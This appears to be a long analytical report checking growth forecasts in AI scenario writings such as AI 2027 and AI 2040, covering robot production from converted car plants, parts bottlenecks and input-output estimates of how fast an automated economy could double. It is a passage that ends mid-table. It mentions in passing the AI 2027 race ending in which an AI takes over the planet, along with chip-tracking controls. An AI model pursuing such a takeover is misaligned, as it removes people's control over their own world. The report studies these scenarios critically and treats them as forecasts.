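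*AI 2040* gives the longest answer to this question, but part of that answer is assumed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when it has reason to. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project gives something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening.

The plan confines AI-assisted growth to monitored special economic zones for two reasons. The first is the balance of power. Alexander gives the example of a US economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years (1.25^10, or about 9.3). The second reason is that the technology behind cures for cancer could also help someone make biological weapons. The zones also keep huge factories out of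 people's neighbourhoods.

These controls depend on tracking chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries could follow nearly all of them to licensed data centres. Robots would be harder to count because their motors, gears and frames can come from many more suppliers. Controlling the computers that run the robots would help, but less if a robot could work with an ordinary chip on board.

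The buildout would also carry a political risk that ordinary industry doesn't have. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if it collapses, so that neither side could restart the race with much more computing power than before. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, found the technology roughly plausible but the politics naive. He could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country in 2030, however good the economics. Mowshowitz doesn't think this part would be especially hard if the economics worked out.

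### Why the answers differ

The table compares the four texts. The ten-year multiples are this report's calculations, except for the 200-fold figure in *AI 2040*.

| Text | What gets built | Yearly growth | Output after ten years | Who permits it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Robot factories that copy themselves | 30% or more, possibly several doublings | 14 times at 30%; about a million times at two doublings a year | Governments that remove barriers, perhaps first for military production | Regulation and resistance; a few years of delay for robots |
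| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Medicines and other new technology | 20% in developing countries, as a dream scenario | 6 times | Regulators and governments, within existing constraints | The outside world, data, complexity, people and physical laws |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI that does office work, then robots | 10–20% may be possible | 2.6 to 6 times | Companies that adopt AI and governments that respond to it | Slow adoption; physical work may buy some time |
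| *AI 2040* | Robots, housing and data centres | About 85% by 2032–33, with a limit of 100% | About 200 times for the world in the 2030s | The United States and China, by treaty | Agreed limits on computing power and robots |

Differences in how capable AI is expected to become explain little of the gap between these growth forecasts. Amodei's country of geniuses and the expert-beating AI in *AI 2040* have roughly similar abilities, but Amodei forecasts growth of 10–20% and *AI 2040* forecasts 85%. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they expect AI to affect output with long and variable lags, so they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

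Aschenbrenner and Amodei also largely agree about the speed of research. Aschenbrenner imagines the technological progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade, and Amodei predicts about the same speedup for biology. If better technology normally raises income per person in rich countries by 1–2% a year, progress ten times faster would raise it by roughly 10–20% a year. This rough calculation matches Amodei's range, though he doesn't derive it this way. Several doublings a year would also require machines that replace almost all human labour and can quickly build more of themselves.

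Most of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about how far extra intelligence can replace time, experiments, permission and materials. Aschenbrenner thinks it can replace nearly all of them after a delay. Amodei expects it to find ways around them gradually, with some limits remaining. In *AI 2040*, permission is deliberately kept scarce, while the physical inputs can grow fast enough to make a limit necessary.

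Aschenbrenner's evidence is mostly indirect. He writes that very fast growth follows fairly directly from economists' models, and he points to the same past accelerations as Hanson. The models allow such growth if machines can replace labour throughout the economy, but whether they can is disputed. For robots, he relies on progress in hardware and expects hundreds of millions of AI researchers to solve the remaining problems. This is a reasonable argument about software, but it provides no estimate of how long a robot factory would take to build another.

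Amodei, who used to work in biology, draws on the history of that field and presents his views as informed guesses. Cases such as CRISPR are good evidence that some discoveries waited for someone to have the right idea, but they don't show how much of a factory's construction time is spent waiting for ideas. Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about new technology, because economies depend more on human choices and are harder to predict.

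The AI Futures Project has gone further than either of them in quantifying its assumptions. It bases the growth figures in *AI 2040* on an economic model, and has published a supplement on the economics and an interactive tool for exploring growth. Critics can therefore dispute particular inputs, although the model can't establish that its inputs are right. Andy Masley, who reviewed the scenario before publication, had no idea whether AI could substitute so readily for human inputs in the economy, but found it surprisingly difficult to find holes in the conclusions if that and the other assumptions were granted. Mowshowitz calls the economic projections overly optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

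*AI 2040* also gives little independent support to the robot economy in *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean worked on both, and the later scenario repeats the claim that automated industry could double in about a year. Timothy B. Lee, one of the sceptics Mowshowitz quotes, sees a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like Lee, do not, and finds that both sides hold their views so intuitively that meaningful discussion is difficult. The two sides could argue about something more specific, such as estimates of how long particular factories take to build and equip.

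## Checking the first year of output from converted car plants

People have to build the first robot factories, because the robots that could do it don't exist yet. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how many robots converted car plants could make. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so a company that bought and converted a tenth of the car plants might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so it can probably afford the plants with $50 billion, half a percent of its value. They then project a million robots of all kinds a month by the middle of the year.

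The first figure is roughly right. A million cars a month is slightly high, since US plants have lately built ten to eleven million cars and light trucks a year. Output per square foot roughly supports the seemingly arbitrary swap of one robot for one car. Epoch AI estimates that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot, and that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots. The robot figure is less certain because it is based on the robot maker Agility's target of 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant, which Epoch AI reduces to 6,000 for its estimate. The plant currently makes 150 to 500.

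The step from 100,000 to a million a month is harder to explain. At the same density, making a million humanoids a month would take about 133 million square feet, slightly more than the US car industry would occupy at a million cars a month (this report's calculation). OpenBrain would have to convert nearly every car plant, pack the robot lines much more tightly, or get most of its million from vehicles and assembly machines made elsewhere.

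Weight alone doesn't rule out making a million robots a month. A tenth of the car industry makes a hundred thousand cars a month, which weigh 200,000 tons at two tons each. That is nearly three times the weight of a million 70 kg robots, which is 70,000 tons (calculated for this report). But a robot has many small, precise joints that a car doesn't have, and someone has to make the parts for them.

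### Which parts run out

Todd argued in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though it could take much longer. One reader objected that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck, and that the main problem is the flow of materials. Epoch AI's parts list, which compares the world's current output of each component with the number one humanoid needs, supports this objection. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the growth in output needed to build a million humanoids a month.

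| Part | Humanoids a year if all current output went to them | Growth needed for 12 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12 times |
| Torque sensors, precise encoders | 1,250,000 | 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.6 times |

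A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force. The reducer lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers. More dexterous hands would raise that number, perhaps threefold or more, since Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand.

Batteries are not a problem at this scale, because if each robot carried 2 kilowatt-hours, 12 million robots would take about 1% of the world's annual battery output (this report's calculation). Chips are harder to judge. Twelve million onboard computers is few compared with annual smartphone sales, but processors that can run a capable AI model may have to come from the same advanced factories as data-centre chips. The rare-earth metals in the motors' magnets belong with the other raw materials.

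Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production because it requires only micrometre precision and no clean rooms. Epoch AI considers a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 plausible if demand suddenly surged at the end of 2027, a range that includes the 24-fold increase in the table. But the increase in the story happens in less than one year, rather than the three years in Epoch AI's estimate.

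### How long a conversion takes

Tesla is now carrying out a version of the plan. Early in 2026 Elon Musk announced that the company would stop making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, and use the space to build Optimus robots. In October Tesla reported that the first production-quality robots had come off the line (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). That was about nine months after the announcement, within the six to ten months that Epoch AI gives for retooling an American car plant.

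The Fremont line has a design capacity of a million robots a year, or 83,000 a month, close to the 100,000 in the *AI 2027* sum. Tesla has not published its actual output. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported several hundred a week in September, with hands that break and suppliers that can't keep up. A rate of 400 a week would be about 2% of the design capacity. According to 易, Musk said that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least another year, because Optimus has about 10,000 parts and the slowest one to arrive limits how fast production can grow. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the carmaker XPeng and the robot company Boston Dynamics have the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

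On Musk's timetable, Tesla needs at least 21 months from the decision to reach about 87,000 robots a month. Retooling takes less than half of that time, and the rest is spent raising output once the line exists. A checker who counts only the retooling time will get a date for that output that is much too early.

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their buildout with the Second World War, when carmakers switched to making planes and tanks, and assume that superintelligence makes the conversion about five times as fast. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan is a well-known wartime case, though Ford built it from scratch instead of converting a car plant. Construction started in spring 1941, the first complete bombers came out in autumn 1942, and the plant reached a rate of about one an hour in 1944. The rural site had too little housing nearby, and many workers left. The Army also kept changing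 the design after Ford had made expensive steel dies for an earlier version. A new kind of robot would probably go through similar design changes as its makers found out what broke.

Willow Run's three years would shrink to about seven months at five times the speed. The race ending allows close to that, with roughly six months from the creation of the zones to a million robots a month. The slowdown ending allows four or five months, from February to the middle of the year, which would require a speed-up of seven to nine times (this report's calculations).

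Other wartime industries also took years to scale up. In Epoch AI's figures, annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in tank production from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing, but the industry still took four years to build. In the forum discussion *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter roughly estimated from the data that combat aircraft output rose tenfold in the first year or two and then about doubled each year.

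The argument for the factor of five is mostly that, in the scenario, almost a million AIs that think much faster than people coordinate the work by directing the workers and keeping track of the suppliers. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this "with a massive grain of salt" and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

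They are right to discount it, because the builders of a data centre mostly install equipment that other companies have already made, whereas a new robot line needs machine tools and parts that nobody yet makes in sufficient numbers. Better coordination can reduce idle time and mistakes, which probably account for a lot of the delay in any large project, but it helps less when a supplier first needs new grinding machines. We can't determine from the wartime record or the data-centre story whether the factor of five should be two or ten.

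### What AI-directed workers could add

Forethought has tried to estimate what people could produce under AI direction. The AI would instruct each worker, use recordings of the work to redesign whole processes, and adjust plans as projects went on. None of this needs better robots, so it could start as soon as the AI was good enough and workers and regulators accepted it.

Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. It attributes a factor of two to better individual work, because studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organisation contributes a factor of three, roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. Another factor of two comes from office workers moving to manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

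These factors probably can't simply be multiplied together. Top firms are more productive partly because they have better workers, so the factor of three already includes some of the first factor of two. They also often have better machines, which AI advice can't supply. And doubling the workforce without adding equipment would not double output. In a simple textbook model where labour accounts for two-thirds of production costs, it would multiply output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. If the factor of three also covers all the gains from better individual work, the total is 3 × 1.6, a little under five (this report's calculation). But Forethought's figure could also be too low, since AI direction might make people more productive than today's best workers.

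The number of workers matters less in the first year of robot production than this estimate might suggest. Epoch AI calculates that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need around 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The United States could find that many without moving most of its office workers into factories. The story needs AI direction to make the work faster, especially at the companies that make reducers and sensors. A tenfold rise in national output would not by itself show that those companies could install new equipment in weeks.

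### Where production stands in late 2026

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had about 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. American factories installed almost 38,500 in 2025, and the converted plants in *AI 2027* would build that many every twelve days. The IFR counts professional service robots separately, and its *Press Releases* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

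Humanoids are still a small business. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in all of 2025. They shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and its rival Unitree over 7,000, while Galbot shipped roughly 1,100, UBTech roughly 1,000 and Leju roughly 650, according to Counterpoint figures in 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026).

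Few of them do factory work. More than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and another 19% to guiding visitors and customers. Manufacturing and logistics received 13% and 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Some of these do real work. AgiBot's robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and a Galbot model passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March. The Galbot model has two arms on a wheeled base, so "humanoid" is a loose category.

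Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by about a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide totals of 19,100 and over 22,000, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. This gap is only about one doubling, and the choice of which machines to count makes a much larger difference, as this report's calculations show.

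| What counts as a robot | Units a month | Doublings to a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids for factories and warehouses, first half of 2026 | 660 | 10.6 |
| All humanoids, third quarter of 2026 | 5,300 | 7.6 |
| Industrial robots, 2026 forecast | 55,000 | 4.2 |
| Industrial and professional service robots, 2025 | 71,000 | 3.8 |
| Wheeled robots and drones, 2025 | 4.1 million | Already above it |

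The last row uses Epoch AI's production estimates and consists largely of robot vacuum cleaners and small drones. People cite the IFR's totals, but not these products, as evidence for a robot economy. Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a programmed task. They could help to build a robot factory, but they could not replace the people who install its machinery. A humanoid that a person controls remotely does not replace a worker either, so a checker should ask who or what controls the robots in any factory demonstration.

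People also often mistake announced capacity for output. A news story about Fremont could accurately mention a capacity of a million robots a year while the plant makes a few hundred a week. Cumulative totals can also mislead readers about the production rate. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives a figure of 20,000 robots for AgiBot, which counts every humanoid the company had made by September. In the first half of the year, AgiBot made about 1,600 a month.

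The humanoid figures also provide a rough check on the dates. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so they were doubling about every six months. If that continued until February 2028, when OpenBrain starts buying car plants, makers would be shipping about 43,000 a month, which is also roughly the most that the current supply of planetary reducers could support. Reaching a million a month would then take a 23-fold increase. At the wartime growth rate of US fighter plane production, this would take about three years, until early 2031. At five times that rate, it would take a little over seven months, until around September 2028, which is too late for the slowdown ending's projection but in time for the race ending (this report's calculations).

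## Estimating how fast an automated economy could copy itself

A million robots a month would be a fast start, but later growth would depend on how long the factories, mines and power stations needed to make the robots take to produce another set of themselves. Researchers have estimated this first doubling time in four ways, each time assuming that AI can do every job cheaply while machines and production methods stay roughly as they are today. The estimates range from a few months to about two years, mainly because they include different amounts of the economy.

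### Weighing a car factory

The car factory in the appendix to *AI 2027* is Tesla's Shanghai plant. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess its weight by comparing its floor area with that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 593,000 tons. The true figure is probably lower, since a skyscraper needs stronger supports. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in under five months (this report's calculation).

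The arithmetic is correct, but a car plant cannot make the stamping presses and paint shops that another car plant would need. Much of the 1.5 million tons also arrives as sheet steel, batteries and finished parts, after other companies' mines, smelters and power stations have done most of the work of producing them. By the same reasoning, a port that loads cars onto ships would "make" its own weight even faster. If everything that supplies the plant weighed five times as much as the plant, the whole chain would need 2.4 years to produce its own weight, even if it could make factories instead of cars (an illustrative calculation for this report).

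Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "napkin math" and use it as one of several reference points. It shows that heavy industry can process its own weight in material quickly, but it can't support an estimate of doubling time.

### Dividing capital by output

Forethought counts dollars instead of tons and covers all of US manufacturing. A factory with $1 billion of capital that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a second factory in a year. Forethought gives manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion, which implies it would take about two years for manufacturing to pay for a copy of itself.

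Both figures should be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* release lists manufacturing at $2,684,488 million in 2022, or $2.7 trillion. For capital, CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's data, lists $579 billion of fixed assets that year for hotels and other accommodation alone. The error doesn't change the answer of two years, because both numbers are wrong by the same factor of a thousand. Forethought's summary formula is also inverted, since it divides yearly value added by capital instead of capital by yearly value added. Readers can find this mistake by checking the units, because dollars must be divided by dollars per year to give a number of years.

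Some corrections to the two-year figure raise it and others lower it. Forethought says human labour makes up very roughly half of costs. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* series gives $1,024 billion for manufacturing in 2022, excluding benefits. That is 38% of value added, so "half" is a little high but reasonable. If robots and computers cost as much as those wages, $1.66 trillion a year would be left for new capital, and the payback time would rise to 3.3 years. Forethought expects robots to cost less than people, and expects the gain from running factories at night to exceed the robots' cost.

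Some of the new capital also has to replace what wears out. At 8% a year, wear would use up about $430 billion and lengthen the payback time from two years to 2.4. Compounding shortens the time needed to double the stock, because new machines start producing before the whole stock has been copied. People often treat payback time and doubling time as equal, but a stock that yields half its own value each year, all of it reinvested at once, has a payback time of two years and doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years (all this report's calculations).

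Forethought gets from two years to "1 year or less" mostly by assuming that superhumanly capable AI would make factories a further two to four times as productive. This is a guess about better management, so it does not belong in an estimate for today's methods.

Manufacturing also can't grow alone. *Total US Manufacturing*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts manufacturing at 10.2% of GDP in 2023, or 17.1% including its purchases from other industries. For every dollar of value that manufacturers add, their suppliers in other industries add about 68 cents, using mines, power stations and lorries that aren't counted in the $5.4 trillion. A good deal of what manufacturers make is also food, medicine and fuel, which can't be installed in a new factory.

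### How soon a robot pays for itself

Forethought's other method assumes a robot that can do any physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much work, and skilled AI direction doubles that, so it does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, roughly what humanoids cost now, it pays for itself in five months.

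Robots could not double in number that fast, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a manufacturer spreads that cost over ten years, each year's robots cover a tenth of it. But if the number of robots doubles every year, manufacturers need a second full set of factories within the year, so each new robot has to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost.

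Suppose that factories account for $20,000 of today's $100,000 price. With a doubling time of T years, the full cost of a robot in thousands of dollars is 80 + 20 × (10/T), and T must equal that cost divided by 240. Solving for T gives about 1.1 years, or 13 months, and a full cost of about $263,000 per robot (this report's calculation). Forethought adds that a five-month doubling would mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all.

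With these two corrections, Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years. It then cuts this by up to half, assuming that human engineers and managers account for half of a robot's cost and that AI would replace them almost for free. The result is again about a year, though Forethought trusts this method less than the first. It gives the initial doubling time as "on the order of a year" in the main text but ends the appendix with "a few years".

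A robot's payback time depends heavily on the prices assumed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor at $30 an hour, every hour of the year, pays for itself in six weeks. That wage measures what a robot saves its buyer today, but robots' work will sell for far less once they are plentiful. However much revenue robots earn, buyers also can't get more of them than factories have the capacity to build. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output, so other industries largely determine the growth rate.

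### Tracing purchases between industries

Input-output tables cover those other industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy of linked industries could expand. In simplified form, the equation is

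x = Ax + dBx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A is a table of the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. B is a table of the capital each industry needs in place per dollar of yearly output, such as presses and buildings. d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and g is the growth rate. All output therefore goes into current production, replacing worn-out capital or expansion, leaving nothing for households.

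Rearranging the equation gives (I − A − dB)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. If multiplying a list by a matrix only scales the list, the list is an eigenvector of that matrix and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If all the industries depend on one another, exactly one mix of industries can grow in fixed proportions with positive output in every industry. That mix is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and one divided by that eigenvalue is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain.

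An economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand. The figures are invented for this report.

| To produce $1 a year | Materials used up | Machines in place |
|---|---|---|
| Materials industry | $0.20 | $2 |
| Machine industry | $0.40 | $1 |

Suppose that each year a tenth of the machines wear out and the economy makes $50 of materials and $100 of machines. The materials industry uses $10 of the materials and the machine industry uses the other $40. Each industry needs $100 of machines, so the total stock is $200. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 are added to the stock, which therefore grows by 40% a year. The matrix gives the same answer, since its largest eigenvalue is 2.5 and 1/2.5 is 0.4.

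The same example shows how cruder methods overestimate growth. A machine industry that got its materials from outside would need only its own $100 of machines, so it could add $90 a year and grow by 90%. Counting the plants that make the materials cuts that rate by more than half.

The starting mix also affects growth. If the economy used the same technology but made $100 of materials and $50 of machines, it would need $250 of machines in place. Half of the new machines would replace old ones, and the remaining $25 would allow growth of only 10% in the first year.

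### Binder's data and results

Binder does this calculation with official US tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries, and government data on roughly 60 types of equipment and structure. Machines wear out faster than buildings, so he replaces the single d above with separate rates, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. He also adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private industry could not run without them.

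The model represents labour as two more industries, robots and computing. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 is based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, Binder finds that the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The range for computing extends well past a tenfold increase, so growth could be slower still if AI needed far more chips per worker, at least until computing became cheaper.

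He also varies how many hours a week the factories run. Many plants run one or two shifts, so robots could get more output from the same equipment. In his "emergency" case, plants run day and night with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation, and in his upper limit they run all 168 hours of the week.

Construction time slows growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. In the two-industry economy, a six-month delay before new machines start work would lower the growth rate from 0.40 to about 0.33 (this report's calculation). The average delay is about half the construction time, since some materials arrive on the first day and others on the last. Binder's summary assumes an average delay of six months for structures, which corresponds to a year of building, and one month for equipment.

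The table converts his growth rates into months per doubling. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the estimate includes | Today's hours | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Part of the output going to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, doubling every 9 to 14 months if it reinvests everything. The growth rates are continuous, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g. A rate of 0.59 doubles output in 1.2 years. Treating it as 59% annual growth would wrongly give 1.5 years.

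Slow construction has a fairly small effect on the doubling time. Epoch AI finds that new factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. A two-year build means an average delay of about a year. In the emergency case, before counting the extra mining and energy costs, that delay lengthens the doubling time from about 12.6 months to 14 (this report's conversion of Binder's rates).

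The result isn't peculiar to American industry either. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation, using coarser tables, for other rich countries, and the average is 1.3 years at today's operating hours. Germany is slowest at 1.8 years. He leaves out Britain and Ireland because their data give implausibly fast growth.

On these figures, the claim in *AI 2027* that a self-sufficient zone economy would double in about a year is reasonable. The 7.6-month doubling time implied by its appendix is shorter than any of Binder's results that include construction delays, so it would require either better technology or a lot of outside supply.

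The agreement on "about a year" is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates involve some of the same people. Forethought thanks Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of output with capital. Arnscheidt did earlier work on the project that became Binder's series, and Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought note, commented on it. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Forethought. Binder's tables improve on the cruder methods, but they test the same idea in more detail.

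### What the robot economy cannot make for itself

Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so a chip from Taiwan counts as if it came from an American plant that could expand along with everything else. A real zone would start with low closure, so it might assemble robots and pour concrete while buying its bearings, chips and machine tools from outside.

Suppose a zone makes 95% of what it needs, by value, and doubles in size every year. Suppose also that outside suppliers can at first sell it ten times as much as it buys, and that their capacity grows by 3.5% a year. The zone's demand would reach that capacity after three and a half years. To keep doubling after that, the zone would have to cut the share it imports almost in half every year, from 5% to about 2.6% and then 1.3% (this report's calculations).

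A high closure figure can hide a serious gap, because a part's share of total value doesn't show whether production can continue without it. Epoch AI's reference humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, the precision gears likely to run short first if humanoid production grew quickly. These may be a modest part of the robot's price, but the robot can't walk without them. To make its own reducers, a zone needs grinding machines, and the bearings and controllers inside those machines. A checker can trace a few such parts back through the supply chain to either the zone's own factories or an import. The input-output tables aren't detailed enough for this, since one row may cover both ordinary chips and the most advanced ones.

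Low closure also explains some of the fast growth that forecasters cite as precedent. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but those industries could draw materials, machines and workers from a much larger world economy. Their growth is a precedent for a young zone, which also has outside suppliers, but not for an economy that has to copy itself.

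### Getting there from today's economy

The doubling time of about a year applies to an economy with the best mix of industries for growth, and no country has that mix. Machinery is 1.1% of US output and would be 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* first treats the change as an investment problem. Investors put a fraction s of GDP each year into an automated sector that starts from nothing and reinvests all it makes. If c is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output and g is the sector's yearly growth rate from reinvestment alone, the sector matches the old economy after (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s) years. Binder gets about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and about twelve years if they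 put in 0.1%. Investing 130 times less only somewhat more than doubles the wait, because most of the sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries. Each year, an imaginary planner chooses which to expand while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow, so Binder uses it as his measure of the whole economy. Energy doubles in 2.4 years if plants run day and night and new capital works at once, and in about four years with realistic construction delays. Allowing for ordinary saving as well raises that to four to five years. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

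Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their materials would save a few months at most, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share, because people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect far more, writing that there is "lots of stuff in the human economy to cannibalize". Both views can be right at different scales, because a zone with 1% of the country's industry can grow quickly by buying scrap and second-hand machine tools from the rest of the country, but a whole country has no such outside supply within its own borders.

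A scenario therefore has to specify whether the zones or the whole country is doubling. If robots could replace all workers from mid-2028, when the zones open in the race ending, national energy output would double around mid-2032 to mid-2033 on Binder's timetable, two years or more after the AI takes over the planet (this report's calculation). The designs in the story are "generations ahead" of human ones, which would shorten this time, but how much would need a separate estimate. Binder's model passes 20 million robots only around the fourth year, while the zones in *AI 2027* would make that many in 20 months at a million a month, although that total includes many machines that Binder would class as ordinary equipment.

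### Where the estimate could be wrong

Input-output tables record averages, but the next factory may have to use poorer ore or a worse site than the average one. It may also cost more than the tables suggest, because the official figures value existing capital after wear, and a half-worn press can still turn out nearly as many parts as a new one. If new machines cost 50% more than the recorded value, growth in the two-industry economy would fall from 40% to 23% (this report's calculation). Binder's data are also biased toward slower growth, because part of the recorded depreciation is obsolescence, which would not occur if technology stood still. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also allows for new plants that match the most productive existing ones instead of the average. The net effect is uncertain and could plausibly move the answer by many months either way.

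An economy full of robots would have very different prices, but that doesn't affect a growth rate calculated from tables in dollars, as long as each industry's product is uniform. If the price of materials doubles in the two-industry example, each dollar of machines uses twice as many dollars of materials, and each dollar of materials needs half as many machines, so the growth rate is still exactly 40%. Prices would distort the estimate where one row mixes cheap and expensive goods whose proportions change. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay for general readers, does not try to convert physical growth into GDP, so its doubling time is not a GDP forecast.

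These estimates also depend on robots replacing all the labour that the growing industries need. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that even when machines do most tasks, the ones still left to people, which they call "weak links", limit output. Binder replies that people freed from other work could take on these tasks. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at 14 months each (this report's calculation). The reply works if most people can learn the remaining tasks, such as untangling cables, but much less well if the tasks need rare skills or a machine has to stop each time until a person arrives. Binder is more convincing in saying that doctors, lawyers and babysitters don't matter here, because a self-copying industrial economy would hardly use them.

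Vasco Grilo raised a more general objection when he reposted the interview with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). Grilo accepts that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks they "say very little about its likelihood". He is right about the tables, which describe what factories could do if AI ran them and their owners reinvested the output. Binder partly agrees, and writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right". But Binder also argues in the essay that slow adoption would only delay the explosion and that competition between countries would defeat attempts to forbid it. The input-output calculation provides no evidence for these claims, which are about politics and business.

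## Judging how much shorter the doubling time could become

A doubling time of about a year assumes that the robot economy makes things much as factories do today. The more dramatic endings require the doubling time to fall to weeks or days. Forethought thinks it could, based on how costs have fallen in other industries and how fast living things multiply.

### Experience curves

If robots and the machines that make them cost half as much to produce, the same effort builds twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so it collected estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs in other sectors. This report converted those estimates to produce the last column.

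| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
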